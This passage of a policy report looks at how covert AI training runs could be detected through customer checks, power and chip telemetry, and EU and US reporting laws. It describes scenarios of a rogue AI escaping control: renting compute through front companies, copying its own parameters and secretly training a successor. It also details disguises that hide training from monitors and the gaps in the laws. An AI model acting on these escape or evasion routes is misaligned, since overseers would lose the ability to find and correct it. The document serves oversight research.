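If a provider's readings show that a customer is training a model on 2,400 chips, they confirm only that the customer is doing what it said it would do. Training is legal, and many of these customers rent chips for it. Dozens of declared runs have probably been larger than the Malaysian job. Even where laws require developers to report large runs, the provider has nothing to report if a job is below the threshold.

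In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, imagines a rogue AI that contacts a cloud provider and arranges to run on its machines. He says nobody would switch it off, because it would be paying for the service or because whoever was paying would not know it was there.

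The provider therefore has to question who is behind the customer, which ordinary checks are not designed to do. The company in Kuala Lumpur had a valid registration and three directors who were Malaysian citizens. A passport check would have found nothing wrong, and it would not have revealed whose instructions they followed. A front company for a rogue AI could also have real directors, who might not know they were working for an AI.

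The money is harder to explain than the paperwork. A newly registered company with no known product would need a source for $20 million, and a provider can ask where the money comes from and who owns the parent company. But much of the industry looks like this. Huang and Lin interviewed Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, who put $5 million into a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and leased them to customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. A start-up with one large investor and no revenue would look much the same to a sales department. Shared records would help here too, perhaps more than they help with counting operations, because a director, address or bank account linked to several unrelated customers is suspicious whatever the size of the job.

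A provider also has to be willing to learn about its customer. When the Malaysian data centre faced stricter questions about its customer, it suggested using a different company for the contract. The American rule of November 2026 makes that choice riskier when the customer is from China or another listed country. If the customer were a front company with no connection to those countries, the data centre would still risk losing about $20 million in rent by asking questions.

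## Experiments in recognising training from power and chip readings

A provider or inspector who doubts a customer's account of its work could check it against what the machines are doing. Hourly electricity records are too coarse for this. In 2026, several research teams tested whether more frequent power readings, or readings from the chips themselves, can distinguish training from other work, and whether they still can when the operator disguises the training.

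### Why training has a beat

In ordinary pretraining, each chip works on its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others before any of them starts the next step. Chips draw more power during the calculation than during the exchange. Since they all do this at the same time, the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls, often about once a second.

Estimates of the size of this swing differ. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to protect the grid from the swing, the power draw of large clusters may drop by 80–95% within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the swing using published measurements. In this model, the calculation takes 55–80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. A shallower swing is harder to detect, so tests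 using this model don't make detection look easier by exaggerating the swing.

The interval between power swings also varies. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large jobs on H100 servers in which it ranged from one second to tens of seconds.

Inference lacks the regular power rhythm of training. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips that switch between reading a prompt (high power), writing the answer (lower power) and idling. Customers' requests arrive at irregular times, so thousands of chips answering them do not switch between these states at the same time.

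A regular swing in data-centre power use has already shown up on a real grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, reports that the Virginia utility Dominion recorded a swing of about 0.40 cycles per second, or one every 2.5 seconds, in a year of fast grid measurements. The swing first looked like a grid stability problem, but the measurements showed that it came from the work cycle inside data centres.

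### Detecting the beat at a site's meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a meter on a site's electricity supply could pick out training without the operator's cooperation. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. A main job takes 90% of the computing load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (short further training of an existing model) share the rest. The main job is a large training run in half of the simulations and inference in the other half. The detector has to tell the two apart from five minutes of power readings.

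The beat of a training run drifts, which makes the run harder to recognise. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A simple test that looks for a strong swing at one fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady beat, but 59% when the beat wandered by 0.1 cycles per second.

The team therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint, wandering tone. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power swings at 23 different speeds, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the middle value for that frame. Then it looks for the best path through the frames, picking one speed in each:

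score = (sum of swing strengths along the path − number of steps moved between speeds) ÷ number of frames

A real beat gives a high score even if it drifts, because the path can follow it with only a small penalty. Inference may swing strongly at one speed in one frame and at a distant speed in the next, and the penalty for jumping between them cancels most of the gain. One inference example scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, which the researchers set so that 1% of simulated recordings without the main training run would exceed it.

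At that false-alarm rate, the detector found every run when the beat drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% at the largest drift tested. It also found every run when the main job made up as little as 20% of the load. The experiments did not include smaller shares. A GPT-4-sized run spread over three months at Microsoft's Atlanta site would use about 1.5% of the site's capacity, and declared training jobs there would have their own beats.

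The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, so the recorded load is almost flat. The detector found 32% of runs with one-second averaging and 33% with one reading a second. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast swings before sampling; otherwise it needs about 3.4. These requirements are modest for an instrument, but a meter that records the load hourly falls far short of them.

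### When the operator tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising training, at 46 settings in all. The detector still found at least 95% of the runs at 43 of these settings. The strongest disguise, a later variant of one of the eight, hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

A pretraining run lasts for weeks, though, so an observer gets many more chances to detect it. The researchers simulated 200 runs with the strongest disguise for a full day each and combined the evidence from successive recordings. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they caught 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% by the end of the day. For 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not build up over time, so this test would probably never flag them, however long it ran.

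Disguising a training run also made it less efficient. In trials with a very small language model of 30 million parameters, the strongest disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality of prediction, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings in the operator's favour. Another disguise needed 267% more computing and was less effective, since the detector caught every run that used it within six hours.

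If the 93% overhead held for large models, a 10^25 FLOP run would take 5,600 H100s for 100 days instead of 2,900, and draw 6.8 MW instead of 3.5 MW. Renting the chips would cost about $46 million instead of $24 million. An operator who disguised the power readings this way would have a larger site to hide from other observers. But the 93% was measured on one small model and one data set, and nobody knows how it changes with model size. Kimpson and colleagues also say they may have missed a better disguise.

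### What the simulation leaves out

All of these results come from synthetic data. The training half of the simulation uses Ko and Zhu's published figures, though they could not check their model against measurements from a whole facility because companies keep those private. The inference half is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues wrote it from descriptions of how inference systems schedule their work and have not compared it with real recordings. They plan a test with many chips and an external meter but do not yet have the hardware.

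The detector also searches only a limited range of step rates. Measurements on H100 servers suggest that some jobs take ten seconds or more per step, which is too slow for that range. An inspector could extend the range to slower jobs by using longer frames.

A more basic limit is that the meter detects regular cycles, whatever their cause. In a separate test, the researchers gave three classifiers (programs that sort recordings into training and other work) several non-training loads with a similar rhythm, including a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, an oscillation in a chip's own power controller, and inference requests that arrived in regular waves. For each load, the classifiers labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training. Some ordinary inference, such as running a large batch of test questions through a model overnight, may also be mistaken for training.

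Cryptocurrency mines should be easier to distinguish from AI training, though the study did not include a mine. Mining machines do not exchange results as training chips do, so nothing makes them all pause at once. A fast meter could therefore help tell the two apart, which hourly readings cannot do.

Finding a beat does not reveal how large the run is. Total energy looks like the obvious way to measure that, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that it gives only a loose limit. The energy per operation changes with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same electricity bill can pay for very different amounts of computing. The limit they derive comes down to a division:

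most hidden operations = energy that honest work could explain but may not have used ÷ least energy per hidden operation

They measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector could not use the power readings to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the chips could do in that period at their declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do more operations per second at lower precision. This upper limit is deliberately cautious, but a schedule they constructed did hide at least 41%. An inspector with extra powers, such as the power to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, could lower the limit to 5.9%.

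If the 5.9% figure carried over to a site with 100,000 H100s, it would leave room for about 5×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4. A power meter is therefore much better suited to enforcing a rule that forbids training at a site than one that limits its FLOP.

### Readings taken at the chip

A meter on a site's electricity supply measures the combined power use of thousands of chips. Other researchers have measured single chips or small groups, where the readings are more detailed and they could use real hardware.

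Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into Nvidia chips. Every second, these give nine readings, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is, but none of the customer's data or code. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, including cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, on nine chip models from a laptop chip to the B200. A classifier given 30 seconds of readings labelled 98.2% of the runs correctly. It wrongly labelled about 3% of the non-training work as training.

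The disguises and the classifier were also improved in turn over five rounds. In the last round, the person hiding the run could study the classifier's inner workings. The improved classifier still caught between 43% and 87% of recordings that used new disguises of this kind. When training was spread over several chips, it caught at least 99.6%, because the traffic between the chips provided more evidence. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the largest group had only eight chips, so it does not show how the method would perform on a cluster of thousands.

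In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current about 10 million times a second. They did not use the chip's own counters because an operator who controls the software could falsify them. From five seconds of current readings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before.

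A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so the probe relies instead on the noticeable drop in power when the chip updates the model's parameters at the end of each step. Inference never includes this update. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. Their improved classifier caught at least 99% of recordings for three of them and 48–88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the update itself raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

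Both classifiers learn from examples of training, so they can miss training disguised in a way that resembles none of those examples. The most recent of these studies, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), uses no examples of training. An inspector records the work that the operator is allowed to do, and a monitor then flags anything that looks different. In a test on one H200 with a similar probe, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

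This approach depends on a complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the whole recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. When he left it out of one part but kept it in the part that sets the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector can catch this second mistake by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. An operator who tampers with the recording could also stop the alarm from going off, and that check does not always catch the tampering.

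| Study | What it reads | Tested on | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of the whole site, at least twice a second | Simulation | At least 96% of undisguised runs, at 1% false alarms per five minutes | A meter on the site's supply |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters in the chip, once a second | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy; 43–87% against the hardest disguises | Software on the host machine, and protection against tampering if the operator is the suspect |
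| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cables, 10 million times a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy; 48–88% against the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with the extra rule | A probe beside the chip, and probably constant monitoring on site |
| Kimpson | Current in the chip's power cables, 200,000 times a second | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training recordings | A probe, and time on the operator's chips to record the permitted work |

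The best method depends on who is monitoring whom. Chip counters suit a cloud provider that manages its customers' servers, because a customer cannot alter them without breaking into the host. The whole-site method would be most useful to landlords, who currently know the least about what is running and could put a fast meter on the power line.

If the operator is the suspect, as in a government inspection, Rahman and Tajdari's method needs chips that protect the counters and sign each reading so that nobody can forge it. They leave designing that protection to hardware researchers. An outside probe does not need this protection, but somebody has to attach the probe and make sure it stays there.

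### False alarms across many sites

Even at 96% or 98% accuracy, false alarms add up in a search of a whole industry rather than a single site, as they do with satellite images.

The 2023 survey cited earlier put the number of data centres above 10 MW at up to 1,325. If each had a suitable meter and ran Kimpson and colleagues' five-minute test all day, a false-alarm rate of 1% over 288 recordings would give about three false alarms per site. That is up to about 3,800 a day in total, and inspectors would soon stop responding to them.

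The day-long test brings this down by combining the recordings. It compares each recording's score with those of 5,000 simulated recordings without the main training run and calculates p, the share of simulated recordings that scored at least as high. It then multiplies a running total by 1/(2√p). A recording in the middle of the range (p = 0.5) multiplies the total by 0.71, and one in the top 1% multiplies it by 5. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds 1,000. Five recordings in a row from the top 1% are enough to trigger it, but the effect of a single unusual recording soon fades as ordinary ones shrink the total.

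With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, the 1,325 sites would produce about 1.3 false alarms a day, or roughly 480 a year, which a well-staffed inspectorate could follow up. In the simulations the rate was slightly higher, at 3 false alarms in 2,000 days, which would mean about two a day across all the sites.

The 0.1% is the chance that an innocent site ever sets off the alarm, however long the test runs. It becomes a daily rate only if the inspector resets the total to its starting value each morning. Without the reset, the 1,325 sites would produce one or two false alarms in total, if each site's recordings are independent of one another. At a real site they may not be, since the same background job can run for weeks.

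If one of these sites held a covert run with the strongest disguise, the test would have an 87% chance of catching it on the first day and would also raise an average of 1.3 false alarms. An alarm that day would be real about 40% of the time. The odds that an alarm is real should improve quickly as the test resets each day, because chance false alarms move from site to site while a detectable run keeps setting off the alarm at the same one.

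That reasoning fails for innocent work that is also rhythmic, such as some scientific calculations, because a site running it would set off the alarm day after day. If 1% of the 1,325 sites ran such work, 13 would set off the alarm every day, ten times the number of chance false alarms. The estimate of 1.3 false alarms a day is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast. Inspectors would have to visit these sites once and keep a list of known causes.

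Many alarms would also be correct but of no interest, because they would come from companies that train models openly. An alarm matters only where the operator has said it does no training or where a rule forbids training.

Chip probes have the same problem with false alarms on a larger scale. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours is 2.7 a day, or about 6,500 a day across 2,400 chips, the most that the Malaysian customer could have rented. A large run would set off alarms on most of the chips at once, so an inspector could ignore isolated ones. None of the chip studies has tested this approach on a real cluster.

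### The meters that exist

Some fast meters have already been installed to keep the grid safe. The recorders that Dominion used are a type that normally reports 30 or 60 times a second, far more often than the beat detector needs. According to Cheerla, Southern Company, another American utility, limits the swings in a data centre's power to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. Enforcing such a limit requires measuring the swings. But a site that smooths its power to comply would show a fainter beat on the grid side, so an inspector would have to place the meter closer to the chips.

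Even the slower readings that grid operators collect at substations, about once a second, may reveal a training job running at several sites, because the sites' loads move together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variation in load at N sites follows a single common pattern. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, the measure is (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N, which is one third for three unrelated sites and 1 for three in perfect step. In a test on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, it distinguished synchronised periods from normal ones much better than chance. The paper aims to help grid operators plan their reserves, but the same measure would also show them which sites were working together.

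These instruments mostly monitor large sites. A data centre that draws less than 10 MW in total cannot break Southern Company's 10 MW limit, so the rule gives no reason to check the 3.5 MW site of a 10^25 run on H100s or the 4 MW site of a 10^26 run on Rubin chips. Someone would have to install a meter there deliberately, and none of these studies reports anyone doing so at a working data centre to look for training. Proposed treaty inspections would give a reason to install one, and a suspicious landlord might also have a reason, but the inspectors or landlord would first need to know the site's address.

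## Laws that require large training runs to be reported

A regulator with no meter at a site can still learn of a training run if the law requires someone to report it. Legislators have tried putting this duty on the developer, who knows everything about the run but will stay silent if it wants to hide it. They have also tried putting it on the owner of the building, the chips or the cloud service, who knows less but may have no reason to protect a customer. The EU requires developers to report. The United States drafted rules of both kinds and then dropped most of them.

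### The EU's 10^25 threshold

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other products. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public or the market. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

These extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to measure, so under the text reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Reaching that threshold would take about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days.

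The developer can contest the presumption, but has to supply the evidence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, for example by submitting test scores, but not that its safeguards make a capable model harmless.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the current text of the rule, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In practice the notice should often come before training properly begins. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts. A developer whose estimate is under the threshold has to keep checking during the run.

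Under the guidelines, the notice should contain the estimated FLOP, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. The guidelines don't list the location of the chips or the name of the cloud provider, so the Commission may not learn where to look even from an honest notice.

Under a second, lower threshold, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is a very small run, about 29 H100s for 100 days. The Commission chose the figure by looking at eight models with roughly one billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

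The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess is not general-purpose, while one trained with less than 10^23 could be if it proved unusually versatile. The developer of a general-purpose model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but does not have to give the two-week notice. The developer of the 10^24 run in the earlier footprint table would therefore not have to notify anyone.

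The EU may change its 10^25 threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that dozens of models would soon exceed it and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

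Raising the threshold would suit the law's purpose, since "high-impact" refers to the most advanced models of the day and the Commission expects the threshold to rise. But it would make the law less useful for detecting covert runs. Matching GPT-4 takes less computing every year, so a model that matches it would fall further below a rising threshold.

### How the EU counts a run

Developers may estimate training compute with the hardware method or the counting method, both of which Epoch AI also uses. In one of the Commission's examples of the hardware method, a language model took 370,000 H100-hours to train, or about 6.5×10^23 FLOP at 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation. The counting method gives about 7.5×10^22 FLOP for another model, which had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens.

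The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 7.7×10^24 FLOP for a run that took 10^25. If the 2,400 chips of the customer in Malaysia were H100s, they would reach 8.3×10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is within 30% of the 10^25 threshold.

The total covers more than pretraining. Developers must add fine-tuning and the computing they used to generate private training data, including data they later threw away. If a developer produces 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. If it starts from an existing model's parameters, it must add the computing that produced them. The main exclusions are:

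- failed experiments and exploratory research;
- tests of the finished model;
- synthetic data that anyone can obtain;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

The last exclusion matters when comparing models by size, because a model that learned from a much larger one can be more capable than its own total suggests.

Like Epoch AI, the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so newer chips also reduce the hardware needed to reach its threshold. If a developer could run all the work at 8 bits and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 165 Rubin chips drawing 0.4 MW for 100 days, roughly the load of ten of the Johor mining buildings.

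Someone who further trains an existing model becomes responsible for the result only if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3×10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit for modifying it would be about 1.1×10^24 FLOP. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

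The developer supplies all of these numbers. *Training compute thresholds*, a study in a collection of external research for the AI Act, treats checking a declared total as a separate problem from calculating one. A rental contract would not be enough to confirm the total, because it does not record how much the rented hardware was used.

### Whether the Act covers a private model

The EU AI Act regulates products, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that a separate article excludes such work from the law altogether.

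Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The guidelines' examples include offering the model through a download, an online interface, a cloud service, a physical copy or a chatbot. It doesn't matter where the model was trained. A company in Texas that sells access to customers in France must comply and appoint a representative in the EU. If a company in Frankfurt trains a model and shows it to nobody, it appears to owe no notice.

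A model that its owner uses only internally still counts as placed on the EU market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. So a developer can't avoid the law by keeping a model on its own servers and selling only the work it does. The law would probably cover a model that a rogue AI trained secretly and used to run an online business with European customers, but probably not one that it used only for its own planning or to help train a successor.

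The Act requires the provider to give the notice. It defines a provider as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A rogue AI is none of these on any ordinary reading. If it worked through a front company, the company would be the provider if it sold access to the model, but not if it only rented the chips. The guidelines assign the role to whoever commissions and markets a model, even when someone else builds it.

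The timing of the notice leaves another gap. The Commission expects early notices from developers who are training a model "with a view to placing" it on the market, but a developer with no such plan has no duty to notify during training. If it put the model on the market a year after the run ended, the duty would begin only then.

All of this is the Commission's interpretation, which in practice binds only the Commission. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the Act means and could read the clause on people's rights more broadly. But it could hardly apply a law about supplying products to a model that is trained outside the EU for private use and affects no one in the EU.

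### Powers since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, order the model changed or withdrawn from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine applies, although a July amendment postponed other parts of the Act.

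The maximum fine of 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. A front company with no revenue would face a fine of at most €15 million, less than the roughly $24 million it would have spent renting H100s for a 10^25 FLOP run. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects that orders to stop using a system will hurt more than fines. That is probably true for companies with customers, but less so for an operator that has none.

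The AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in dealings with the EU. Some of the requests dealt with safety and security. According to Mondaq, others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

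This second group shows, on a small scale, that a missing document can start an inquiry. The AI Office looked for summaries, found none, and sent letters with legal force. But it knew which companies to check because they had released models under their own names. It would not know to look for a summary from an unknown developer with an unreleased model.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, has said the EU has sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Chinese companies were among those that received requests, and the Commission has not named any recipient. The tools she refers to mostly work on a provider that the Commission can write to, so they would be much less useful against an escaped system than against the company responsible for it.

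The Act does cover undeclared models. If the Commission learns of one that presents systemic risk, it can designate the model, which confirms that the extra duties apply. The developer may also face a fine for failing to notify. A scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. Its members are well placed to notice when a public model performs better than its declared size would explain, but they have nothing to examine if nobody outside the developer has used the model.

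Tips from other people could fill some of that gap, but the three channels that the AI Office has opened suit other situations. Help Net Security describes the conditions for each:

| Channel | Who can use it | Use against an undeclared run |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation, with their name and contact details | None formally, because it excludes the duties of general-purpose model developers |
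| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the developer, who can stay anonymous | Good, if a contractor or employee knows what the machines are doing |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on the developer's model | None while the model is private |

A landlord or electricity supplier who suspected a tenant would not clearly fit any of these, but could still write to the Office or the police. A technician hired to maintain the servers might count as a contractor, so the whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three.

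The Office would also need staff to follow up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Most of their time would go to known companies, which sell models and have lawyers to respond to the Office.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would help outsiders match known clusters with known models. A model's absence from it would mean little, for the reasons above.

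Another duty in the same chapter may be more useful against a rogue AI than the notice. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and the Commission considers that these include a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems. A developer who noticed this would have to report it, so the authorities would know about the unsupervised copy before it had trained anything, but not where it had gone. The duty would not help if the developer missed the escape or the model was too small to be covered.

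### The EU's register of data centres

The EU also requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report on them every year, under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a more detailed 2024 regulation, both meant to save energy. The reports give each data centre's name, owner, operator, location, installed power, electricity and water use, and the volume of data that enters and leaves.

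The 500 kW limit is low by the standards of AI. Using Epoch AI's figure of 1.27 kW of IT power per H100, including the rest of the server, 500 kW is enough for about 390 chips, which could complete a training run of roughly 1.3×10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A 10^24 FLOP run on 290 H100s would just escape the requirement if no other computers shared the building, but a 10^25 FLOP run over the same period would exceed the limit more than sevenfold.

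About 200 Rubins, the newest chips, would fit under 500 kW, and at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation they could do 1.2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If a developer could sustain that utilisation at that precision, they could, on paper, complete a run above the AI Act's threshold in a building too small for the register.

Operators report each building's installed power to the register, but not what their tenants compute. High electricity use with little data traffic could hint at training, though a cryptocurrency mine would look the same. The public part of the register contains only aggregate figures, so national authorities and the Commission would have to compare electricity use with traffic themselves, and they collect the reports for a different purpose.

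Reports also arrive late. Operators file by 15 May for the previous calendar year, so a 100-day run that began on 1 January would first appear about thirteen months after it ended. An operator who owned the building and wanted to hide a run would not file. The register is therefore most useful for detecting a covert tenant in an honest operator's data centre, because the operator reports the power used whatever the tenant declares.

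### The American executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, went further than EU law by requiring reports from hardware owners as well as AI developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

Companies developing or intending to develop the most powerful models had to tell the government about planned and current training, how they protected the models' parameters, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

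Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The duty applied regardless of how the owner used the machines or whether they planned to sell a model.

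The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was too high to catch many runs, however. It corresponds to 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, which would finish a 10^26-operation run in 29 days at 40% utilisation. An operator willing to take 100 days would need 29,000 chips, well below the reporting level. About 5,700 Rubin chips reach the threshold at their 8-bit speed, so it would have covered clusters with fewer chips over time if the order had survived.

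The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies, which it did in January 2024. The rules would have required the companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, and to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to meet similar standards.

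A separate proposal in September 2024 would have made the reports from developers and cluster owners a regular quarterly requirement and raised the minimum link speed for a cluster to 300 gigabits per second. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them prominent firms that the government could have contacted directly.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when neither proposal was final. The revocation removed the instruction behind the quarterly reports. The proposal on cloud customers was also based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which he did not revoke, so a later government could return to that proposal more easily.

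The rules of 16 November 2026 on identifying end users bring back part of the idea, but only for overseas data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries.

### State laws and China

American states have since written their own laws, all of which apply to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

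Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety procedures and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not generally require developers to announce that a training run has started. A front company with no revenue would avoid the heavier duties even at 10^26 operations, and one that never released its model would have little to publish. The incident reports are more relevant, because the law counts some losses of control over a model as critical incidents, and the state must also let the public report them. As in the EU, a report from the developer that lost the model would give early warning if people had already been hurt or the model had deceived its developer in a dangerous way.

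New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and will take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator, where large developers must file a statement identifying themselves. Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure aimed at frontier developers.

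SB 1047, a California bill that came close to becoming law in 2024, would have placed duties on operators of large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what the work was for, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons, mainly its focus on model size, and its successor, SB 53, left these duties out. SB 1047 used the order's figure of 10^20 operations per second, so it too would have missed the Malaysian data centre by a wide margin, even if the centre had been in California.

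In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down or Congress could override it.

China regulates AI services rather than model training. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and filings for services that could influence public opinion. The measures set no FLOP threshold, and they exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China, much as the EU excludes research.

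### Who else could be made to report

The rules differ most in who has to speak.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act notice | Developer | Over 10^25 FLOP, for a model meant for the EU market | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU data-centre register | Owner or operator of the building | 500 kW of IT power | In force |
| Executive Order 14110, models | Developer | Over 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 |
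| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Owner of the cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| US cloud proposal of January 2024 | Cloud provider | Foreign customer training a large model | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
| California SB 1047 | Operator of the cluster | Customer renting enough to train a covered model | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Over 10^26 operations; incidents | Took effect January 2026 |
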